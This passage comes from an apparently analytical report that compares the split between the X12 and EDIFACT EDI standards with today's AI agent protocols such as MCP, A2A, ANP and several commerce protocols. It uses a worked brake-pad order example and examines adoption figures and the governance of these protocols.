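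Converters sometimes help one technology replace another. Choi cites a history of electricity supply by Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn, in which the invention of a converter between direct and alternating current tipped the contest between the two. The simple model can also produce this result if the foreign standard is better in itself. Suppose it is worth an extra $3,000 a year to the company with 40 home partners. Moving alone would still lose the company $20,000 over five years with a translator that keeps 80 percent of the value, but it would gain $2,500 with one that keeps 95 percent. Companies would then start to move without waiting for the rest.

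A good translator therefore mostly preserves the split if the two standards are about equal, as Aronoff and Hsing judged X12 and EDIFACT to be. If one is clearly better, the translator lets companies switch to it without losing partners who still use the other. The same would apply to agent protocols if AI models became good at translating between them.

### Why neither standard took over

Models of network effects often end with one winner. In the best-known one, by the economist W. Brian Arthur, users choose one after another between two technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. A few early choices, perhaps made by chance, can give one technology a lead that grows until everyone chooses it. Katz and Shapiro likewise assume that a network's value depends on its total size.

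An EDI user cares much less about how many companies use a standard overall. A hospital in Ohio gains nothing when another thousand French parts makers adopt EDIFACT, because it will never send them a message. In the switching model, only a company's own partners count. If the standards are equally good, a company gains from switching alone only if more than half of its partners use the other standard, and the gain must still cover the switching cost.

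The economist Stephen Morris showed that a new practice can spread from a small group through an entire network if each person has enough contacts who have already adopted it. It stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members deal mostly with one another. American health insurers, hospitals and doctors are such a group, and so were British retailers and their suppliers. EDIFACT could be the larger standard worldwide and still make little progress among them.

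A company with partners in both groups can support both standards, as Texas Instruments did, and then neither group has to change to reach it. This kind of translation also keeps a split in place, because the companies best able to spread a standard from one group to the other make it unnecessary for the groups to agree on one.

Agent protocols may have fewer such barriers if one tool serves users in many industries, because its maker then has reason to care about the total number of users. If agents mostly deal with a company's regular suppliers, their networks will look more like EDI networks.

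### Was the EDI split a harmful lock-in?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that harmful lock-in is rare, and they dispute that the QWERTY keyboard is an example. They count lock-in as harmful only if someone knew of a better option at the time and the gain from switching would have exceeded the cost, so later regret is not enough. When both conditions hold, they argue, somebody could usually have made money by organizing the switch, for instance by subsidizing the first users to move.

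EDI clearly meets the first part of this test, because a common standard was a known alternative in 1992 and X12's members voted for it. It is much less clear whether the gain from switching would have exceeded the cost. The RTI figures don't measure this, companies needed translators anyway, and those with mostly domestic partners had little to gain. The message gap also made switching costly for some users, especially in health care.

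Odette's move to EDIFACT supports Liebowitz and Margolis, because car makers and their associations organized it. Nobody did the same for most American industries, which could mean the gains there were too small to be worth the effort.

But that conclusion assumes that whoever could organize a move would also profit from it. X12 and EDIFACT were what Arthur called unsponsored technologies: no one owned them, so no owner could subsidize early users and earn the money back later. White and colleagues point out that a large company may see little return on a better system if most of the initial benefit goes to its suppliers. The suppliers may not invest either, if they expect competition to force them to pass the savings on in lower prices. A move can therefore be worthwhile for an industry as a whole even though no one in it is willing to pay for it.

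A later NIST study, *A Cost Benefit Analysis of an Automotive Industry Solution* (Muller, 2010), offers a possible example. It examined shared software for managing shipments of car parts between continents, and projected a 400 percent rate of return and a payback period of less than three months. If this was right, car companies had been passing up a remarkably good investment, which Liebowitz and Margolis would find hard to explain. However, these figures were a forecast to help managers decide, and projects often perform worse than forecast.

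On balance, the split between X12 and EDIFACT is a weak example of harmful lock-in. Conversion was affordable, each standard served its main users well, and nobody has shown that a merger would have saved more than it cost. The differences in how large customers used the same standard are a better candidate. Detroit's car makers gained little from disagreeing about whether a carton belongs inside a pallet, and they could have settled on one reading far more cheaply than a whole country could change standards. They had little reason to agree, because their suppliers paid for handling the differences.

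## How MCP, A2A and other agent protocols work

Suppose City Garages, the chain that ordered 200 brake pads by EDI, now leaves its ordering to an AI agent. The agent uses MCP to read the chain's stock database and finds that brake pads are running low. It then uses A2A to order more from the parts maker's agent, which runs on another company's computers.

### Reading the stock database through MCP

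MCP involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the AI model, here City Garages' purchasing software. The server is a program that gives access to something outside the host, here the stock database. The host creates a separate client to connect to each server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), this separation keeps the full conversation in the host and prevents servers from accessing one another. If the agent also uses an email server, that server receives no stock data unless the host sends it.

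A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are actions, such as looking up a part. Resources are data that give the model context, such as the chain's purchasing rules. Prompts are templates for common requests, such as a weekly reorder list. The model can choose tools by itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call.

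The client first requests a list of tools. The stock server's list might include this one:

```
{"name": "get_stock",
 "description": "Current stock of a part across all garages",
 "inputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "part": {"type": "string",
              "description": "Supplier's part number"}},
   "required": ["part"]},
 "outputSchema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
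     "on_hand": {"type": "integer",
                 "description": "Single pieces, not boxes"},
     "reorder_at": {"type": "integer"}},
   "required": ["on_hand", "reorder_at"]}}
```

MCP defines the outer labels, such as "description" and "inputSchema", and the server's developer wrote the rest. The two schemas list the data that go in and come out. From the description, the model can work out that this tool will tell it how many brake pads are left. The client then sends the call, shown here without some routine web headers:

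```
POST /stock HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: get_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "get_stock",
   "arguments": {"part": "BP-7"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "garage-purchasing", "version": "1.0"},
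     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so network equipment can route or block the call without reading the body. The "_meta" block contains the protocol version, the client's name and any optional features the client supports. Each call includes this information because the current specification doesn't allow a server to rely on anything from earlier requests. Any copy of the stock server can therefore answer any call.

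The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to reject a call that lacks the version or the client's capabilities. The "otters" sample in the project's July announcement leaves out both, presumably to save space, so a server that follows the specification would reject it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows a complete call. Developers who copy samples can have the same trouble EDI programmers had with Adient's guide, whose sample message contradicted its code list.

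The stock server replies:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
     "text": "{\"on_hand\": 35, \"reorder_at\": 60}"}],
   "structuredContent": {"on_hand": 35, "reorder_at": 60}}}
```

Stock is below the reorder level, so the agent decides to buy. If it had used a nonexistent part number, the server could have returned a plain-language error message. The client should pass such messages to the model, which can correct the number and try again. If the server needs more information, such as which region to search, it returns "input_required", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

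### Sending the order through A2A

A2A assumes that City Garages' agent cannot look inside the parts maker's agent. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client sees a public description of the other agent, a task number and the stages the task passes through, but not that agent's tools, memory or model. The parts maker's agent may well use MCP to check its own warehouse, but City Garages would not know.

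The public description is the Agent Card, a JSON file that the client normally finds at a fixed address on the company's website, ending in "/.well-known/agent-card.json". A client can also get the card from a registry, or a developer can enter its location by hand. The parts maker's card might be:

```
{"name": "Parts Maker Sales Agent",
 "description": "Takes orders for brake parts and filters",
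 "version": "1.0.0",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://agent.partsmaker.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "order-parts",
    "name": "Order parts",
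    "description": "Confirms price and delivery date",
    "tags": ["orders", "brakes", "filters"]}]}
```

The interfaces are listed in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The skills help the client decide whether the agent is suitable. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". A skill needs a name, a description and some keywords, but it has no schema for an order, whereas an MCP tool at least lists the fields it expects.

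Even a card this short is easy to get wrong. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organizations that publish an Agent Card, but a client that follows the specification can read only ten of those cards.

City Garages' agent now sends the order. The format follows the sample calls in Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, without the login details:

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
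A2A-Version: 1.0

{"message": {
   "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "messageId": "msg-1",
   "parts": [
     {"text": "Please supply these brake pads by 15 December."},
     {"data": {"order": "4711", "item": "BP-7", "qty": 200,
               "price": 14.25, "due": "2026-12-15"}}]},
 "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}}
```

A2A defines the fields "message", "parts" and "data", but City Garages made up "item", "qty", "price" and "due", so the parts maker's agent has to work out what those mean.

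For a simple question, the other agent can answer with a single message. An order takes longer, so it creates a task:

```
{"task": {
   "id": "task-88", "contextId": "ctx-19",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED"}}}
```

A task can be in one of eight states, apart from a technical placeholder:

| Stage | States | What could be happening to the order |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Submitted, working | The parts maker's agent is checking its stock |
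| Interrupted | Input required, authentication required | It needs a decision or a login from City Garages |
| Finished | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | It has confirmed the order, hit an error, stopped on request or declined the task |

Suppose the parts maker can deliver only 150 brake pads by 15 December. Its agent changes the task to "input required" and asks whether the other 50 can follow on 18 December. City Garages' agent accepts in a new message with the same task number. The parts maker's agent then completes the task and attaches the result, which A2A calls an artifact. If City Garages requests the task at this point, it receives:

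```
{"id": "task-88", "contextId": "ctx-19",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
 "artifacts": [{
   "artifactId": "confirmation-1",
   "parts": [{"data": {
     "customerOrder": "4711",
     "deliveries": [
       {"date": "2026-12-15", "pieces": 150},
       {"date": "2026-12-18", "pieces": 50}]}}]}]}
```

City Garages can check the task at intervals, keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen, or give the parts maker's agent a web address to send notifications to. Notifications suit an order that waits overnight for a warehouse manager, because neither side has to keep a connection open. Ghumare warns that the same notification may arrive twice, so City Garages' software must not treat the second one as another delivery.

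Two developers could easily build clients that handle the "returnImmediately" setting in the order differently. According to Ghumare, a client that leaves it out waits until the task finishes or needs input, which can make a long job time out. Google Cloud's description is consistent with this. But one online copy of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the call to return immediately in every case, so a developer working from that copy might not plan for a wait.

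The state "completed" means only that the parts maker's agent has finished its work. The parts maker may not have promised to deliver, and the task's artifact could contain a refusal. X12 has a purchase order acknowledgment for a promise to deliver, while A2A leaves the promise to the artifact, in whatever words or fields the parts maker's developer chose.

### ACP, ANP and the need for a bridge

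IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) did much the same job as A2A until the two merged in August 2025. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2026) describes ACP as a way for companies' agents to exchange messages through ordinary web requests without waiting for an immediate answer. A message could combine different kinds of content, like an email with attachments. Clients could also find agents that were offline, which was useful on networks cut off from the internet.

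The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for agents that meet on the open internet and have no common registry. Each agent has a decentralized identifier, a line of text such as "did:example:partsmaker" that leads to a file with the agent's public key. Others can use the key to check the agent's signature, so no central body has to vouch for it. ANP agents describe themselves in linked data, a format that connects field names to definitions on the web. In simplified form, a description might begin:

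```
{"@context": {"name": "https://schema.org/name",
              "description": "https://schema.org/description"},
 "@id": "did:example:partsmaker",
 "name": "Parts Maker Sales Agent",
 "description": "Takes orders for brake parts and filters"}
```

Duan (2026), in *AI Agent Communications in AI-Native 6G Network*, notes that A2A agents cannot interact directly with ANP agents. Suppose the parts maker had only an ANP agent. As with X12 and EDIFACT, fixing one failure would expose another. City Garages' client would look for an Agent Card and find none. If a programmer gave it the ANP description instead, the client could parse the JSON file but would find no "supportedInterfaces" and so no address for the order. If the programmer also supplied an address, the client would send an A2A message requesting an operation that the ANP agent does not have. City Garages would also have no decentralized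 identifier to prove its identity.

A bridge between them would publish an Agent Card for the ANP agent, convert the messages and keep track of the task. Identity is harder to convert than message format. If the bridge signs orders with its own key, the parts maker can verify the bridge but not City Garages. If the bridge holds City Garages' key, City Garages has to trust whoever runs the bridge not to place unauthorized orders in its name.

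### Where the protocols stop

All four protocols specify how to wrap and send a message. They differ more in how they handle its content.

| Layer | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | HTTP, or a direct link on one computer | HTTP or gRPC | HTTP | Peer to peer over the internet |
| Syntax | JSON-RPC | JSON, JSON-RPC or gRPC's own format | Multipart messages, as in email | JSON-LD, a linked data format |
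| Message type | Calls for tools, resources and prompts | Messages and tasks | Messages, including for long-running work | Agent descriptions and messages |
| Data elements and codes | Schemas written for each tool | Free text, files or any JSON | Content of many media types | Terms linked to definitions on the web |
| Options in use | Stated in each request | Listed on the Agent Card | Listed in the agent's description | Listed in the agent's description |
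| Contract | Outside the protocol | Outside the protocol | Outside the protocol | Outside the protocol |

ANP comes closest to EDI's dictionaries, because its field names can link to public definitions. But agents share a definition only if they link to the same one. A car parts group and a retail group could each publish its own definition of "price".

MCP's documentation shows what can go wrong when each tool has its own schema. One sample weather tool returns "72°F" as text. Another returns a plain number, and only its free-text description gives the unit, Celsius. The second tool's schema would accept either 22 or 72, so a program that checks only the schema would miss a Fahrenheit value returned by mistake, though a model that reads the description might catch it.

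The brake pad order has the same weakness. The price of 14.25 has no currency, and no equivalent of EDIFACT's code AAA marks it as a net price. City Garages could add a "priceType" field, but the next supplier may call the same field "basis" or not expect it. Names can also clash, because MCP doesn't require tool names or server names to be unique across servers. An agent connected to two servers may find a tool called "search" on each.

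Zhu and colleagues found similar gaps in laboratories. They argue that neither an MCP schema nor an Agent Card can express a measurement's units, calibration and uncertainty, or an instrument's need for exclusive use. This is too strong for units, since any developer can add a field for them, but a client cannot count on the field being there or always having the same name. They propose a new protocol for laboratory instruments, which so far exists only as a design. The VDA and the grocers behind UCS did much the same when they wrote formats for their own industries.

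A2A does have a counterpart to EDI's implementation guides. A2A Protocol's documentation describes "profile extensions", which narrow what a message may contain, for example by requiring all structured data to follow one schema. An association of car parts makers could publish such an extension, and the parts maker could then add this to the capabilities on its card:

```
"extensions": [
  {"uri": "https://carparts.example/orders/v1",
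   "description": "Orders must use the car parts schema",
   "required": true}]
```

City Garages' client can check this line before it sends anything. If the client does not support the extension, the parts maker's agent should reject the order. Rejection is safer than guessing, but it can divide the users of one protocol. Google's *A2A Extensions* says that anyone can define and publish an extension. If retailers and car parts makers publish different ones and make them mandatory, the two groups' agents will be unable to trade with each other even though both use A2A.

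### A test of what the protocols cannot express

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro tested five protocols to see whether a group of agents could use them to make a decision together under agreed rules (*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, 2026). Their example is five agents deciding whether a proposed computer system meets compliance requirements.

The paper scores each specification on six requirements drawn from theories of organization, earlier research on groups of software agents, and rules for companies, such as the EU's AI Act. A specification gets two points for fully supporting a requirement, one for partial support and none if the requirement is absent. The scores count only what the specification itself defines, not what a developer could build on top of it.

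| Requirement | What a protocol would have to define | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join, leave and receive roles | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation | How agents challenge claims and reply | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Quorums, rounds and how to settle the result | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent | How to keep minority views on record | Absent | Absent | Absent |
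| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log that can reconstruct the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Points out of 12 | | 1 | 1 | 2 |

ANP scored zero. The fifth protocol, ERC-8004, which records agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain, scored two. None of the five supported any requirement in full. An A2A message could carry a vote as data, but A2A gives the receiving software no way to check that the sender was entitled to vote or had voted only once.

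Kang and Diponegoro think extensions could fill all six gaps in A2A, but found that nobody had proposed such an extension. MCP would be harder to adapt, because each agent would have to act as both client and server at once, and the group would need a lasting record. They conclude that group decisions need a new layer above the existing protocols.

Some of the scores are debatable. MCP earned its single point partly for its sessions, which the July release removed a month later. A2A got no points for human escalation, although a task can stop and wait for a user's input. Kang and Diponegoro wanted defined conditions for involving a person, such as low confidence in a decision, but a more lenient reader might have counted that pause as partial support. ACP earned one of its two points for negotiation messages such as "propose" and "counter". The short descriptions of ACP by Zhu and colleagues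 and by Duan don't mention such messages, so that point is uncertain too.

The low totals matter less for trade than they may seem to. City Garages and the parts maker can agree on 200 brake pads without a vote. X12 and EDIFACT would probably also score close to zero, and companies have used them to trade for decades. These standards could leave so much out because companies put the missing rules in implementation guides and trading partner agreements.

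The six requirements partly overlap with those agreements. Two companies can agree in advance who may place orders, which orders a manager must approve and what records to keep, which fall under the requirements for membership, escalation and audit. But the requirements do not cover the terms of trade. If City Garages' agent misreads a stock figure and orders 2,000 brake pads, neither A2A nor the six requirements determine whether the chain has to pay for them. A signature on an Agent Card can show that nobody has altered the card, but it does not show that the parts maker will honour what its agent agrees to.

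EDI partners could settle such questions before the first order because they had to prepare the connection together anyway. A2A removes much of that preparation. City Garages' agent could find a new supplier's agent card and place an order the same morning, before anyone at either company had discussed the terms.

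## Where agent protocols are converging and where they are splitting

City Garages' agent can order from a new supplier in a morning only if the supplier's agent uses the same protocol. A shared protocol has become more likely since 2025, because the largest AI companies have converged on MCP for tools and A2A for messages between agents. They have not agreed on how agents should shop, find one another or prove who they work for.

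### How the main protocols came under one roof

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its competitor OpenAI adopted it four months later. OpenAI first added MCP to its software kit for building agents and had added it to ChatGPT's developer mode by September 2025, according to *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. The two companies later wrote an extension to MCP together. OpenAI had enough users to attract toolmakers to its own format, so its decision to adopt MCP removed the most likely cause of a split over tools.

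Google announced A2A in April 2025 and in June transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Competitors had good reason to avoid a protocol that Google could change alone. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) notes that after the transfer, the founding partners included Amazon and Microsoft, Google's main rivals in cloud computing.

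In August 2025, IBM merged its ACP into A2A, the only one of these steps that reduced the number of protocols. ACP had been public for five months, with little time to build an installed base, whereas the X12 committee was thirteen years old when its members voted to replace their standard.

The Agentic AI Foundation followed in December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave it MCP; OpenAI gave it AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents; and the payments company Block gave it goose, an open-source agent. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examined its charter. The top tier, platinum membership, is capped at eight companies: Amazon's cloud division AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier shares a single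 board seat, and the other members have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto charter changes and the admission of new projects.

A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) first reported. Any of the three companies with a veto could have blocked the move, and none did. That is better evidence of cooperation than a joint press release, but MCP and A2A are still separate specifications. The foundation's *Projects* page lists them alongside eight other projects. The companies do not seem to think the work is finished. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported in November that AI rivals were working together on protocols for agents.

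### What the adoption figures count

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 526 million downloads of MCP's Python and JavaScript kits | 30 days to 9 August 2026 | Every copy that a person or an automated system fetches |
| 14 million downloads of A2A's Python kit | Same period | The same |
| More than 70,000 possible MCP servers | February 2026 | Programs that appear to offer an MCP connection |
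| More than 150 organizations behind A2A | August 2026 | Declared supporters |
| 421 providers with an Agent Card, 258 of them with a valid one | Undated | Public files in one directory's network |
| No Agent Card on 28 large websites | August 2026 | Public files on well-known sites |

The download figures come from an audit on the personal site veda.ng. A company that rebuilds its software 50 times a day could add 1,500 downloads a month without adding a user. Many developers also download MCP without choosing it, because another company's kit includes it. These problems affect both protocols, so the ratio between them is more informative than either total. In Python, MCP leads A2A by more than twenty to one. The audit also found only 803 downloads of a JavaScript package called "a2a", but that is probably the wrong package, since the A2A project keeps its JavaScript kit under the name "a2a-js".

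The same audit checked 28 major consumer and business sites for Agent Cards and found none, though 12 to 14 of the sites had published llms.txt, a plain text file that helps language models read a website. Large companies will evidently publish a new kind of file if it takes little effort. An Agent Card takes more effort because the company must also run and protect a live system that is open to strangers' agents.

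API providers, whose business is connecting software, are further along. In *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the directory APIs.io lists 421 providers with cards and grades 61 percent of the cards as valid. APIs.io still describes most published cards as "not actually A2A", which fits API Evangelist's count of ten readable cards out of 65 but contradicts the 61 percent figure. A valid card shows only that a client could contact the agent, not that any client has.

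Membership is even weaker evidence, because a company can back A2A without connecting its agents to another company's. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that companies use A2A in production in supply chains and financial services, and Linux Foundation material adds insurance and IT operations. Much of this use may be on private networks, where a web crawl can't find it. None of the counts above measures the most useful figure, the number of pairs of companies whose agents exchange real work.

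According to an illustration caption in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a November explainer (Rijo, 2026), only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't name the firms, date the count or define "use". The explainer also lists seven companies that offer A2A support, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SAP, so either the 22 firms are a different group or "use" means something stricter than support. Without the list of firms and a definition of "use", the figure is weak evidence about whether A2A is succeeding.

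### Are MCP and A2A rivals?

Google designed A2A to work alongside MCP, and most published research treats the two as complements. But a developer can also present a whole agent as a single MCP tool. The parts maker could offer a tool called "place_order" and have its sales agent handle the orders that come through it. City Garages would then not need A2A.

Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, tested this approach by building the same system twice, once with MCP and once with A2A. A user describes something in plain English, such as a library with books and authors, and the system produces a formal model that other software can turn into code. One agent coordinates the work, and another uses a language model to write the formal model. A third checks the syntax with an ordinary parser, and a fourth uses a language model to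 compare the result with the request. If either checker finds a fault, the coordinator passes on the feedback and asks for another attempt. The researchers ran both versions on 30 requests, 20 of them complex.

| Measure | MCP version | A2A version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination element in the code | 4 | 10 |
| Steps each time one agent delegates to another | 2 | 6 |
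| Requirements fully met, out of seven | 5 | 6 |

A2A and MCP both only partly met the requirement for tracing work across agents. They differed on one requirement, multi-turn conversations, which A2A supports through its tasks and MCP leaves to the developer. The researchers judged this difference from the specifications because the agents in their system never asked each other for clarification. MCP's current version does cover the simplest case, in which a server requests a missing detail.

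The experiment's design favoured MCP. One team ran all four agents and fixed the order of work in advance, so no agent had to find an unknown agent or wait overnight for a warehouse manager. Other programmers would also have written different amounts of code. Predoaia and colleagues therefore present their results as observations from one project and do not claim that either protocol is better in general.

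Still, the study shows that MCP can do part of A2A's job with less effort, and some developers already use it that way. In online advertising, the standards body IAB Tech Lab has built sample agents that mainly use MCP, with A2A for conversational queries, according to Rijo. The two protocols therefore complement each other in a large system, but either one can handle simple delegation.

This could cause a mismatch if the parts maker offered only an MCP tool and City Garages' agent could send orders only through A2A. But either company could add the other protocol, and the entire A2A version of the York system took fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The rivalry seems more likely to limit A2A's use than to split companies between the two protocols.

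### Shopping, payment and advertising

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. (It shares its initials with IBM's ACP but is unrelated.) Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026, with Shopify, Walmart, Visa and Stripe among its partners. The trade news site PPC Land describes the two protocols as separate standards that do not work together.

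Suppose City Garages also sells floor mats to drivers online. To support UCP, it publishes a file on its website that lists what its shop can do. To support the Agentic Commerce Protocol, it applies to join a programme, submits its product catalogue and then sets up dedicated connections. A converter could rewrite the catalogue from one format to the other, but it couldn't get City Garages admitted to the programme.

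Other protocols handle payment. AP2 proves that someone authorized a purchase, while x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets software pay in cryptocurrency. Forrester reported that Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo announced a Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026 for agents that pay without a person involved. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that UCP, AP2, x402 and A2A cover different parts of a purchase. This is fair for those four, but UCP and the Agentic Commerce Protocol do much the same job, and x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol partly overlap.

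Little trade depends on any of these protocols yet. In May 2026, the software company Originality.ai scanned more than 3 million websites and found 26 that had implemented UCP. Shopping through agents was not yet available in France in July, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from the Autorité de la concurrence, the country's competition authority. PPC Land reports that in Walmart's early sales through checkout inside ChatGPT, shoppers completed purchases about a third as often as those who followed an ordinary link to the shop.

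Large companies are backing more than one protocol. Stripe helped write the Agentic Commerce Protocol and now sits on the council that steers UCP, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. Merchants would then support both protocols, as Texas Instruments supported four EDI standards, and smaller merchants would find this hardest.

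Advertising is split between two protocols, AAMP and AdCP. IAB Tech Lab counts 13 functions that both cover (Rijo, 2026, *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says*). Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, said in September that neither ran at scale. He estimates that custom integrations with the platforms that sell ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 with a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). If each protocol took 50 days, a company could support both in 100 and still save most of the custom work. That saving would weaken the case for merging the protocols, much as translators did for the EDI standards.

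### Finding an agent and knowing whom it works for

A client normally has to know a company's web address before it can fetch the company's Agent Card, and A2A does not define a standard way to search a registry of agents. Several projects aim to make agents easier to find. Microsoft, Google and the AI company Hugging Face wrote Agentic Resource Discovery, which came out in the summer of 2026. Cisco started AGNTCY, now a Linux Foundation project, which covers both discovery and identity. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) gives a commercial reason for the number of competing projects: whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services are easy to find.

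Most of this competition is between drafts. The veda.ng audit also checked its 28 sites for three other discovery files, including drafts for MCP and for the Internet Engineering Task Force, and found none. Existing directories are more of a problem. Dey and Viradecha describe those of the large cloud providers as closed off from one another. The technology company Fetch.ai runs another directory, which had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. Its agents use a chat protocol older than both MCP and A2A, but Fetch.ai has added an MCP connection, so its platform is not completely isolated.

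Identity is harder to settle because it covers several separate questions. Suppose an order for 200 brake pads arrives from City Garages' web address. The parts maker can check that the address is genuine, but *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* points out that controlling an address does not prove legal authority or permission. The parts maker also needs to know which agent sent the order, who it acts for and how much it may buy.

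Different protocols cover agent identity and customer permission. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth identifies the agent making a request, and Visa's TAP also proves an agent's identity. The Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, covers whether a customer has allowed an agent to act on an account. PACT, another draft for the same problem, came out on the same day as Poppy, according to poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*.

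*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and development activity in November and found that Web Bot Auth was the most downloaded identity protocol. It found no clear winner for identifying whom an agent acts for. Edwards runs two companies in this field and so has a commercial interest in calling that question open, but the two drafts that appeared on the same day support the finding.

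The cloud providers already sell their own identity systems. Dey and Viradecha consider it unresolved whether an agent created on Fetch.ai's platform could prove its identity and reputation on Amazon's. An agent can still use an ordinary login to enter another company's system, but its record does not transfer with the login.

### Regional efforts

EDI also split by region, and several official bodies are now working on agents. Bucknall and colleagues report that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have started to develop standards for AI agents. The American initiative at NIST, whose stated aims include American dominance in the technology, has produced a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization. In Europe, the French competition authority has recommended that the industry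 develop its standards openly, without excessive control by a dominant company, but it has not proposed a protocol.

None of this yet amounts to a regional split like the one between X12 and EDIFACT, where companies' daily messages followed different standards. Official standards that arrive after a working protocol can also fail. In the 1980s, international bodies, including a committee of the ITU, developed the OSI network protocols with support from the European Community and IBM. Universities and researchers were already using TCP/IP, the protocols behind today's internet. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards were organizing their work by email over TCP/IP.

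China might turn out differently, because its domestic market is large enough to support a national standard. Companies that deal mostly with one another could adopt it and lose little, as American companies did with X12. The size of the domestic market would matter less to companies that need foreign tools or customers, and those companies could support MCP as well.

### Which splits already matter

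A split between two protocols has practical effects when companies use both for the same job and software written for one can't do that job with the other. By that test, most of the protocols above do not yet create serious obstacles.

| Job | Protocols or systems | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching tools | MCP | Largely converged |
| Messages between agents | A2A, Fetch.ai's protocol, ANP | A2A leads; Fetch.ai's network is a real but partial exception |
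| Shopping | UCP, Agentic Commerce Protocol | Incompatible and in use, with little trade so far |
| Automated payment | x402, Machine Payments Protocol | Partial overlap at an early stage |
| Advertising | AAMP, AdCP | Large overlap, neither at scale |
| Finding agents | Agentic Resource Discovery, AGNTCY and others | Competing proposals, alongside separate cloud directories in use |
| Identity | Cloud providers' systems | Incompatible and in use |
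| Permission to act | Poppy, PACT | Competing drafts |
| Regional standards | Chinese and ITU work | Under development |

### How this compares with EDI

Users such as German car makers and American grocers convened most of the early EDI standards and settled the content of messages as well as the envelope. AI and cloud companies convened the agent protocols, and the Agentic AI Foundation reflects this. Bucknall and colleagues found no advisory body there reserved for companies that use the technology but do not sell it, although a similar Linux Foundation fund for cloud software has one.

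Vendors agreed quickly on general protocols partly because those protocols leave the content of messages to others. An industry that starts to define that content can end up with overlapping protocols, and advertising already has two. If car makers and retailers also write their own, new splits are more likely to be over what messages mean than over how they are sent.

The EDI standards also lasted because companies traded mostly within their own groups. MCP has fewer such boundaries, because an email or database tool can serve users in any industry. Advertising looks more like EDI, since buyers and sellers of ad space deal mainly with one another. A2A's adoption figures do not show which companies' agents deal with each other, so it is too early to say whether its users are forming closed groups.

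Shopping falls somewhere between these cases. Merchants want customers from every AI assistant, so they have no reason to support only one protocol. But supporting both removes much of the pressure on Google and OpenAI to agree on one.

The largest difference from EDI is how few companies have to agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 percent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. That figure includes chatbots that have become agents, so it probably describes consumers better than companies' purchasing software. All three companies support MCP, whereas similar agreement in EDI would have required dozens of national associations.

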